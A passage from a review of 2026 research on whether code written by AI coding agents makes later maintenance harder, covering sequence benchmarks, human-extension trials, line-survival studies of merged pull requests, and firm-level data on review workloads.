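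*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that a poor result late in a sequence may come from a harder task or from worse starting code. SWE-Milestone addresses this problem, which affects most sequence benchmarks, by using the same tasks in both conditions.

But worse code can be either faulty or hard to change, and the evidence from SWE-Milestone points mainly to faults. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate throughout the sequence. Their scores fell because they broke old behaviour and did not repair it, and a single early mistake could make tests fail at many later milestones. Better checks at the time could have caught many of these faults. The effort figures are also mixed. In the middle of a sequence, agents typically took about 17% fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, probably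 because they already knew the code, but their effort rose later as errors accumulated.

Newer benchmarks also make agents build on their own earlier code. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend individual features without showing them the hidden-test results, and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) requires the code at every stage to satisfy all earlier requirements.

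### Comparing agents' code with human code

Orlanski and colleagues applied their measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each:

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
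| Histories in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |

The human projects weren't all polished products. The sample includes 114 projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a like), and their average erosion was 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 for projects with more than 10,000 stars. AI-written code in the human projects probably doesn't distort the comparison much, because most of the sampled commits predate ChatGPT.

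Still, the human projects include web frameworks and scientific libraries, while the agents wrote small command-line tools and web services, which need a lot of branching to interpret commands. Nobody told the agents that the code's structure mattered. The verbosity score also counts patterns drawn partly from habits the researchers had seen in agents' code, so it will naturally flag agents' code more often than people's.

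The rates of decline are even harder to compare, because a "step" means different things in the two groups. For agents, a step is a new set of requirements, and even late in a problem they changed lines equal to about 30% of the program. For a human project, it is the time between two sampled commits, which could be a week or several years. The claim that agents' code erodes five times faster therefore compares rates measured in different units. The gap in levels is better evidence, though it appears to have closed on at least one of the two measures, since GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16.

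A fairer comparison would give agents and people the same task. Chen and colleagues came closer to this by comparing agent and human code only on tasks that the agents had solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, whose score mostly reflects conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 models produced code that scored worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index, an older composite score that takes cyclomatic complexity into account.

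The agents also changed fewer lines than the humans, the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues suggest that the humans changed the extra lines to improve the code's structure. That may explain some of the difference, but the humans also did work over those months that no test covered, and the agents were instructed to make only necessary changes.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a more closely matched comparison of agent and human code in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will have agents redo changes that people made before 2021, starting from the same code and the same issue, and compare the two versions with standard measuring tools. They have published the plan but no results.

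### Whether the scores predict later costs

Some successful projects score badly on these measures. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This lets a programmer change one family without touching the others. Scikit-learn has very little redundant code, but its erosion of 0.41 is above the human average, even though its maintainers were strict enough to reject many of the patches in METR's study.

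Orlanski and colleagues tested whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted how much the agent would spend on the next. The correlation was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of lines was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.50. But length isn't a measure of quality, since an agent has more to read in a longer program however well it is written. Erosion had almost no relationship with whether the next checkpoint passed, and *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) similarly finds that such measures generally don't explain differences in maintainability.

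A weak correlation across many different programs could hide a real effect within each one. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code on 33 tasks. Agents finished the tasks about equally often with either version, but with the cleaner one they returned about a third less often to files they had already edited.

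## Whether agent-written code makes the next change harder

Counts such as erosion and verbosity have so far predicted later trouble poorly. A more direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone make the next change and see whether they succeed and how much work it takes. By this definition, one version of a program is more maintainable than another if the same change succeeds more often on it or takes less work.

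### What a fair comparison needs

An agent may fail at a later change because the task is harder, not because its earlier code got in the way. To separate the two, researchers have to run the later task twice, on code that a person wrote and on code that an agent wrote. They have to keep the task, the agent that attempts it and the tests that grade it the same. If each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

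effect of the earlier code = average of (score on agent code − score on human code)

If an agent solves 60% of a set of tasks on human code and 55% on agent code, the effect is −5 percentage points. Some of that difference may be luck, because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The comparison therefore needs many tasks or many runs.

The two versions should also work equally well before the next change, because an existing bug in one of them is little evidence of how easy the code is to change. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison. One discards the agent's code if it fails the existing tests, and the other keeps it.

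### Rewriting functions and then changing them

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026) uses a method called CodeThread to turn ordinary benchmark tasks into two-step ones. The researchers take a task, such as one from SWE-bench, and delete the bodies of some functions, leaving their names and arguments. An agent writes new bodies from a description, then tries to resolve the task's original issue on top of its own code. In a separate run, the same agent tries to resolve the issue on top of the original human code.

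The agent's functions have to pass every test that the human versions passed. They also have to fail the tests for the issue, which removes cases where the agent accidentally fixed the bug while rewriting the function. The researchers started from 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages, and two of the four models, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, each met both requirements on only a little over half of them.

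The table shows how the share of resolved issues changed, in percentage points, when a model built on agent-written code instead of human-written code. It covers the 406 tasks on which all four models passed the check.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
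| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the 16 comparisons favour human code, three favour agent code, and one is a tie. The FeatBench row provides almost no evidence because it has only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there amounts to one task. Every difference in the Multilingual row also amounts to one task.

Across all 406 tasks, the average drop is about 5.5 percentage points, but it varies a lot by model. GLM 4.7 resolved 39 fewer issues on agent code than on human code, Claude and MiniMax each resolved 25 fewer, and GPT-5 resolved the same number on both.

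The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features, and 8.2 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). It was 6.8 points for tasks that combined features and refactoring, though there were only 22 of them.

Each model attempted each task only once on each version of the code. Across all runs, the two versions gave different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human code in about 292 of these (64.3%) and only on the agent code in about 162 (35.7%). Luck alone would give a roughly even split, so agents probably do succeed more often on the human code. But the 162 cases that went the other way suggest that many of the 292 were also due to luck.

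### What went wrong on the agent's code

The researchers used logistic regression to look for features that distinguished the cases where human code won from those where agent code won. This method estimates how each feature shifts the odds of one outcome while the other features stay fixed, and expresses the shift as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the odds, for example from even to two to one.

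The standard measures of the inherited code explained almost nothing. CodeThread compared the agent's functions with the human ones on cyclomatic complexity, a related measure that penalises nested branches, and two measures of size. All four odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03. Their uncertainty ranges are wide enough to hide a moderate effect, but nothing suggests a strong one.

One size measure was associated with the outcome when the researchers applied it to the follow-up patch instead. When the agent added more code to build on agent functions than on human ones, the human code was more likely to win, with an odds ratio of 1.88. The extra code could be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause, since a struggling agent may write more.

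The inherited code itself differed most clearly in how it checked its input and handled errors. A language model compared each pair of functions and labelled the differences. Where the agent's version had changed this behaviour, the odds ratio in favour of human code was 1.83 (95% range 1.15 to 2.92), which would turn even odds into about 65 to 35.

In one C program, a function that moves data between servers returned zero to signal a failed move to the code that called it. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on. This passed the existing tests, but the agent left the behaviour in place when it worked on the follow-up issue, which caused a test for that issue to fail. In a TypeScript program, the agent had added a "disabled" property to a menu option. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, and all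 nine follow-up tests failed.

Still, the regression as a whole explains only a small part of the differences. The researchers also used a language model to examine 262 cases in which human code won and the agent's functions differed from the human ones by more than style. The model attributed the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and classified most of the other failures as unrelated. If luck produced about as many wins for human code as for agent code, only about 130 of the 292 wins for human code need another explanation, and those 54 cases would be a good part of them. A person checked 50 of the model's labels for the kind of difference and agreed with 48 on whether input checks or error handling had changed, but did not check its judgments about what caused the failures.

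These differences are more like existing faults that the scoring missed than problems that arise later. The C function had stopped reporting some failures when the agent wrote it, and one more test would have shown this. Some of the other differences may be harmless, or even improvements, that the follow-up tests reject because the developers wrote those tests around their own code.

CodeThread also gives agents few chances to write code that makes later changes harder. Each missing function comes with a description of its arguments, errors, edge cases and implementation steps, and its name and location are already set. The agent only writes the missing functions, so it can't, for example, paste a discount rule into twenty parts of a shop's code.

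### Building on a whole series of changes

Agents have more freedom in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, from October 2026. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes each, taken from 50 Python repositories. The researchers applied the developers' own patches in order and kept a sequence only if the tests for earlier changes still passed after each new patch, except where a developer had deliberately changed the behaviour. So if an agent breaks an earlier test, the cause isn't a contradiction between the tasks. The changes are small, with the typical developer patch altering 17 lines in one file.

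Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, attempted the changes, each with two different models. They attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' patches and once on top of their own. Each task started a new session, so the agents had no memory of their earlier work. This gave 1,996 pairs of later tasks.

Both runs start the first change from identical code, so any difference between them on that change must be due to chance. The runs that would later use the agent's own code did 1.8 points better. On the later changes, agents did 5.6 points worse on their own code (95% range 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model showed a drop. The average drop was 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third.

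That measure covers only whether the new change works. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own code.

In 1,349 of the 1,996 cases (68%), the cause is simply that the agent's earlier work already failed some of the earlier tests. Even the best combination completed the first change only about half the time, and SWE-Maintain leaves an agent's failed patch in the code for the next task. In 28% of these cases, the agent hadn't produced a valid patch for the preceding task. In 38%, the inherited code ran but behaved wrongly. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched arguments, though some of the tests in that group may have required the names the developers chose, as the Pylint test required `get_annotation`.

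An agent's mistake in one task can also make it fail a later one. Claude Code was asked to let users of a patch-reading library load a patch from a text string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the library. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

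Agents that inherited failures like this finished with every test passing only 1.9% of the time. The tests were hidden from them and they were asked only to complete the new task, so this result doesn't show that they are unable to repair old faults. A team that merged every patch without running tests would get similar results.

### When the earlier code passes its tests

An ordinary episode-end reward would already give those failed patches a score of 0. To find out whether test-passing patches have hidden costs, the cases to look at are the 647 in which the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests:

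| Agent's starting code | Later tasks | Change in success on the new task | Change when earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

The differences in the last row are indistinguishable from zero. The 95% range is −4.0 to +1.1 for the new task alone and −0.9 to +5.5 when the earlier tests must also pass. The cases with failing tests account for about nine-tenths of the overall 5.6-point drop.

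Agents sometimes do part of a later task early, which could hide any difficulty their code adds to that task. The researchers ran the later task's tests before the agent started it and found only 10 cases where it was already solved. Without those cases and 18 more that they couldn't check, the difference was +2.7 points (range −0.5 to +6.1).

They conclude from this range that any disadvantage is at most half a point. That holds for the stricter measure, but for success on the new task alone, the range in the same cases is −3.8 to +1.6, which is consistent with a disadvantage of three points.

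Success rates can also miss extra work, like the ten extra minutes per change in the online shop example. SWE-Maintain's measure of effort is better suited to detecting it. In the 325 cases where the agent passed all the tests on both versions, it used about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on its own code, though the range of −3% to +8% includes no difference. OpenHands was an exception, using 19% more.

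One case does look like a delayed cost. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had renamed the function `xrange` to `range`. Simplified, the two solutions were:

```python
# Developer: keep the old name working everywhere in the file
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range

# Agent: change only the calls that the task used
for tt in range(2, to_test):
    ...
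```

The agent's solution and the developers' solution both passed the tests for this change and the next one. The developers later added more code that used `xrange`, which worked in their version because they had kept the old name. The same code crashed when added to the agent's solution, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code knew that `xrange` would work. But working with the code that others add later is a large part of maintainability, and no test of the program as it stood could have measured that.

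SWE-Maintain also tested whether six properties of the agent's code, including the size of the change, its complexity and the number of other parts it affected, predicted such failures. None did, but this is weak evidence because there were only 36 failures. Agents did somewhat better when their earlier patch had touched the functions that the next task needed.

### Why the two studies disagree

CodeThread finds a drop of about five points even though the inherited code passed its tests. SWE-Maintain finds little or no drop for code that passed its tests. Faults that CodeThread's tests missed could explain part of the difference.

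The later tasks were also more closely related to the earlier code in CodeThread, where the follow-up issue usually concerns the functions the agent has just written. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes are functionally independent of the earlier ones, and any harm from awkward code would be hard to detect in a task that barely uses it. SWE-Maintain also used newer models, which may write better code or work better with bad code. In both studies, the human version may have an advantage because the models had probably been trained on some of it.

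Together, the results suggest that most of the difficulty agents have so far caused for later agents comes from faults, many of which better tests could have caught at the time. Agent-written code that passes its tests seems to add little difficulty over one or two further changes, but the two studies can't show whether this holds over twenty. The programs in SWE-Maintain are also short, with a median of 1,744 lines, and poor organisation takes more work to fix in a longer program.

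### People extending AI-assisted code

In both studies, only agents made the later changes. The SWE-Maintain researchers nevertheless advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". This advice would be reasonable if agents did all the maintenance, but they do only about 17% of it on the files they create, and people do most of the rest, according to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026).

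The best evidence on people comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled trial with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. Then 75 others each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Forty of them received AI-assisted code, and 35 received code written without AI.

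| | AI-assisted code | Unaided code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that the tests ran | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a commercial score that deducts points for features such as long, deeply nested functions. None of the differences is statistically significant.

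The 37-minute advantage for AI-assisted code could be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, a slowdown of about a fifth. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people for this part of the trial but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The times are also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of those later estimated how long they had worked.

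People who extended AI-assisted code were more likely to make an already complex function worse (55% vs. 31%), but also more likely to simplify one fully (20% vs. 9%). Neither change seems to have had much effect on how long they took.

The trial took place between October 2024 and January 2025, and most of the AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Nobody handed the entire task to an agent, so a person guided and read at least some of the AI's code as it was added, which may have kept out some of the worst of it. Borg and colleagues also handed on only solutions that had passed the acceptance tests. This makes the trial comparable to the 647 cases in SWE-Maintain where the earlier code worked, and the results are similar.

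No newer trial seems to have had people extend code that an agent wrote on its own. CodeThread considered adding this comparison but ruled it out because it would have required recruiting too many developers.

### Whether people and agents need the same code

If code that is easy for people were also easy for agents, testing agents would be an inexpensive way to estimate what people would experience. There is some evidence that the two overlap. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had AI models refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests. The models were 15–30% less likely to break programs with a high CodeHealth score, a measure calibrated to human readers. The score also predicted breakage better than program length did. But the messy programs may have come from harder contest problems, which could explain some of the difference,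 and two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* comes closer to showing cause and effect by changing the code. Agents cleaned up three messy repositories and made three clean ones messier, without changing the programs' behaviour. Claude Code then made 660 attempts at tasks on the clean and messy versions. It did no better on the clean versions but read about 7% less text.

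The saving depended on the task. It was about 11% when the agent had to change several parts of a program, and there was none when the work centred on one very complex function. In one repository, the clean-up had replaced two functions several hundred lines long with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% less text. In another, the clean-up added helpers around the main function without simplifying it, and the agent read 8% more. (The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that they used to define clean code.)

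A 7% reduction in text is minor for an agent, which can read a 240-line function in seconds. A person might need half an hour to understand the same function and could easily miss a branch. People also tire of checking twelve copies of a rule, while an agent can search for all of them if it has a reason to look. Messy code is probably harder for people to work with than for agents, but nobody has measured both on the same code.

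When an agent writes code, there may also be no one who remembers why it looks the way it does. None of these experiments could detect that loss, because everyone who made a later change was new to the code, whether a person or an agent had written it. On a real project, the next change often goes to the person who made the last one and remembers the reasons for it. *Echoes of AI* calls this kind of loss "cognitive debt" and warns that it could build up even where the code itself is fine.

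## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

The experiments on inherited code stopped after one to three further changes. Real projects go on for years, and their histories record when each line changed and who changed it. Researchers have used these histories, along with data from companies, to follow AI-written code after it is merged. But the tasks were not randomly assigned to agents. Agents may get easier tasks than people do, or work for more hurried teams, and reviewers have already rejected the patches they disliked.

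### Outcomes that take time to appear

| Outcome | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | How often someone undoes a whole change | Teams often repair a bad change with another change instead |
| Early rewriting, or churn | The share of new lines that someone changes soon, for example within two weeks | It includes planned improvements and new features |
| Line survival | How long a line lasts before someone changes or deletes it | Bad code can last for years if nobody uses it or dares to touch it |
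| Later bug fixes | How often a fix follows in the same lines or file | Bugs count only once someone finds them, and the last change to a file may not have caused them |
| Security faults | Known vulnerabilities, or warnings from a scanning tool | Many warnings are harmless, and scanners miss real faults |
| Outages | How often the running software fails | Outages are rare, often have several causes, and mostly stay inside the company |
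| Software shipped | Releases or finished features | Features differ in size, and some are no use to anyone |

Early rewriting is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. A team might merge a rough search page on Monday, watch people use it, and rewrite half of it on Thursday. Half the page's lines would count as churn, even though the team had worked sensibly.

How long a line of code survives depends heavily on what counts as removing it. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) traced 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. Half of all lines are gone within 1.3 years if moving or editing a line counts as removing it, but within 3.0 years if only deletion counts. In one large sample of these lines, nearly half of those that changed at all disappeared with their whole file or in a commit that deleted more than twenty lines of it. Deletions like these can remove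 good code along with bad, as when a team drops a feature.

### The patches that reach the main code

Much of the research on agents uses AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that AIDev holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents, dating up to August 2025. A pull request is attributed to an agent if the agent's account opened it, its branch name starts with a prefix such as `codex/`, or its description has a line crediting Claude.

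*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 agent pull requests that maintainers of fairly popular projects had decided on. The maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the merge rate ranged from 45% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

That doesn't necessarily mean that Codex writes better code. A developer who uses Codex reviews its work before opening a pull request, and can throw away a bad attempt without anyone else seeing it. More of Copilot's bad attempts probably become pull requests that a maintainer then rejects.

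Acceptance also depends on the project. In *Merged, Not Measured*, repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Part of this difference may be because agents do better work on some projects, but some maintainers are surely more willing than others to accept agent-written code.

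*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. For Claude Code, this was true even when the human pull requests came from the same authors and projects. Merged agent code has therefore been through a stricter selection than merged human code, and if it lasts just as long, that is partly because of the reviewers' selection.

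### How long agents' lines last

GitClear, a code analytics company, prompted much of the worry about what happens to AI-written code after it is merged. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn was rising as AI assistants spread. This is weak evidence about AI because it compares years rather than AI code with human code, and because GitClear sells tools for spotting the kind of problem it reported.

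Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, tracking each line from its merge until someone changed it or 2025 ended. They compared agent-written lines only with human-written lines in the same repository, to avoid comparing busy projects with quiet ones.

In the first two weeks after merging, the period GitClear uses, people changed 9.6% of human-written lines, 12.0% of lines written by the agent Devin, and 8.3% of lines written by the other four agents, which developers supervise more closely. After adjusting for differences between repositories, agent-written and human-written lines changed at practically the same rate.

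Over the whole period, agent-written lines lasted slightly longer than human-written ones. By the end of 2025, people had changed 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% range 0.75 to 0.93), which means that on a given day people were about 17% less likely to change an untouched agent-written line than an untouched human-written one.

That advantage is fragile, for two reasons:

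- It depends on giving each pull request equal weight. One human pull request added more than 34,000 lines, so a plain count of lines mostly describes a few huge changes. But with a plain count, the ratio is 0.91 and its range includes 1.
- Developers merged the supervised agents' work later in 2025 than most of the human work. When the researchers compared those agents with people in the same repository and the same month, the ratio was 0.96 (range 0.74 to 1.24).

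There is decent evidence that people don't discard agents' merged code faster than human-written code, but little evidence that it lasts longer. The sample also covers some agents much better than others, with only 31 pull requests from Claude Code and 44 from Cursor, too few to draw conclusions about either.

The labels that mark pull requests as agent-written are also imperfect. The researchers inspected 325 merged pull requests with these labels and found that the agent had done all the substantive work in 67%, a person had also contributed in 22%, and a person had done all of it in 6%. Excluding the pull requests they knew to be human-written barely changed the result.

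A line might also survive because nobody has found its bugs yet. If that were common among agents' lines, bug fixes should make up more of the later changes to them. Bug fixes did make up a slightly larger share, at 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines. Multiplying each figure by the share of lines changed gives roughly 10% for agents and 11% for people, but this comparison is crude because it combines a share of commits with a share of lines. It provides no evidence that agents' lines needed more fixing within the period, which was between five months and about a year for most lines.

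### Code that programmers labelled as AI-written

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, using a different way of finding AI code. They searched GitHub for comments in which programmers say that an AI tool wrote the code, such as "generated by ChatGPT". After filtering, they had 19,816 files from 12,749 commits. In their manual checks, 85% to 88% of the files they had classed as AI-assisted really were.

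The comparison code came from the same repository, was in the same language and of similar length, and was written before the repository's first commit with an AI label. Over seven days, people changed the two groups of code by similar amounts. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI-assisted code had more follow-up changes, by more people, and was slightly more likely to need a fix. A small share of the commits accounted for most of the extra work.

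This pattern is consistent with AI code causing problems later, but the researchers took the human code from earlier in each project's life, and only from periods when the project's size was fairly stable. Code in a fast-growing project changes more, whoever wrote it. If programmers started using AI when their projects began growing quickly, the AI-assisted code would have had more follow-up changes even if it was just as good.

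Rahman and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their human pull requests date from the first half of 2025. When they counted changes to whole files, as Mao and colleagues do in much of their analysis, they found no difference between agents and people. The two studies also cover different kinds of AI use. Most of the labelled code came from ChatGPT and similar general-purpose models, and a programmer who pastes in a function from a chat window works differently from one who hands a whole task to an agent.

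The labelled code differed only slightly from the human code on complexity and dozens of other measures. It had less duplication (14% of lines, compared with 28%), whereas SlopCodeBench found the opposite when agents worked alone. Programmers who credit an AI tool may also be more careful than average about what they keep.

### Bug fixes and security warnings

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* looks at bug fixes from the other end. For each fix that a person made, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds the previous commit to the same file and checks whether an agent wrote it. It then divides the share of fixes that follow an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project:

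ratio = share of human bug fixes that follow an agent's commit ÷ agent's share of commits

If Claude Code wrote 30% of a project's commits and the commits were in random order, its commits would come just before 30% of the fixes, for a ratio of 1. The measured ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

These figures are very low, but they probably make the agents look better than they are. Only fixes by people count, and a developer who had an agent write the code may well ask it to fix the bug too. Agents may also work more on new files or documentation, which people rarely need to fix. And the previous commit to a file is often unrelated to the bug.

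To compare security, Mao and colleagues ran CodeQL, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. It gave 10.0 warnings per thousand lines of AI-assisted code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. High-risk warnings were about equally common (0.51 and 0.52), so nearly all of the gap was in less serious ones. AI-assisted code did worse on high-risk warnings in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and better in C++, Java and Python.

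Because a scan can run on the day of the merge, any real faults behind these warnings are unscored faults, not delayed costs.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Agents can also affect a project in ways that don't show up in any particular line, for example by letting the code grow faster than people can maintain it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in whole projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It identified the projects by their Cursor settings files and used the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. It matched the resulting 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted it.

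Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose a project's automatic code warnings rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while those of similar projects without Cursor rise from 100 to 115. The first project would have been expected to reach 115 without Cursor, and 150 is about 30% more than that.

In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. In a further analysis, projects that had accumulated more warnings and complexity later produced less, which He and colleagues interpret as a consequence of the earlier speed.

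This study comes closest of the field studies to observing a delayed harm, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People may adopt a new tool when they are about to start a burst of work. Output would then jump and fall back with or without Cursor, and the extra code would bring more warnings. The researchers matched projects using data from the previous six months, so they couldn't account for what developers were planning for the next two months.

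Faster output doesn't fully explain the rise in complexity, which remained when the researchers allowed for how fast each project was producing code. But a tool can raise complexity by changing how people work, even if its functions are no worse than theirs. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so there may often have been nobody to review the code. The projects also used models from 2024 and early 2025.

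### More code and longer reviews in companies

Companies usually have reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They argue that when a firm adopts depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, rather than on how fast the firm is growing.

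In the August version of the paper, firms that adopted agents wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, where an issue is resolved once the code is in use. That number rose only slightly. The increase could have been chance, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The issues had not grown larger either, based on a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

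The study's November revision, which Woodruff (2026) describes in detail in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Lines of code now rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the last result is on the edge of statistical significance. Finished work has still grown much less than code, but many people's summary of the earlier results, more code but no more software, is too strong. The new estimate for resolved issues is above the upper limit in the August version, so either that limit was less secure than it looked or newer agents did better in the extra five months.

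Releases of open-source software show a similar gap. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Those who had moved all the way to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Some of this gap may arise because an agent can easily split the same work into more commits.

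### What holds the extra code up

Much of the extra code in the firms Chen and Stratton studied was waiting for review. In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also wrote 38.6% more comments on each pull request. Firms responded by moving effort from coding, which fell 22.7%, to reviewing, which rose 43.4%. But adding reviewers is hard because people familiar with the code already do 82.8% of the reviews.

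More pull requests would normally lengthen the queue even if all of them were excellent, but longer reviews and more comments need another explanation. The obvious explanation is that the code arrives in a worse state. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written Pipeline Mag article on the August version, reports two findings that fit this explanation. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, while the size of pull requests didn't change significantly.

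Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule would lengthen reviews even if the code were good. The firms' data can't distinguish the effect of stricter reviewers from that of lower code quality, but METR's study of maintainers suggests that quality is at least part of the explanation, because the maintainers rejected many working patches without being told that an AI had written them.

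Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was a slight decrease. Woodruff interprets this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults. This would also fit the Cursor study, in which small projects with few reviewers accumulated warnings. However, bug reports and warnings are different measures, and the firms in the bug-report study pay for engineering analytics, so they may be more disciplined than most.

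If Woodruff is right, much of the work that agents' code creates is done by the people who read it between submission and merging. A study that starts at the merge would leave out this work, and so would a training reward that counts only the agent's own computing costs.

The firms' data don't cover outages, and bug reports also reveal little about them. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026) mentions that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability. The link doesn't establish cause, since teams that release more often have more chances to break something, with or without AI.

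### Developer speed and two large rewrites

The same article recounts METR's trial from early 2025, which measured developers' speed directly. Experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them faster. The tools in that trial are now old, and METR's later estimates were too unreliable to establish how large the gains have become. The trial is now mainly useful as a warning that developers can misjudge their own speed. Counting lines of code can also mislead. Many of the Cursor projects adopted the tool in the same period that the trial found a slowdown, yet their code output rose three- to fivefold.

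Some recent projects have used AI to produce whole working programs, which is evidence against the view that agents only make more work for reviewers. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, to the language Rust in 11 days. GitHub also used AI to rewrite the software behind its Copilot agent.

Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well. The old program already does what the new one should, so engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results as often as they like. This can reveal many faults that an ordinary set of tests would miss. A new feature has no existing version to compare against, and someone still has to decide what the feature should do.

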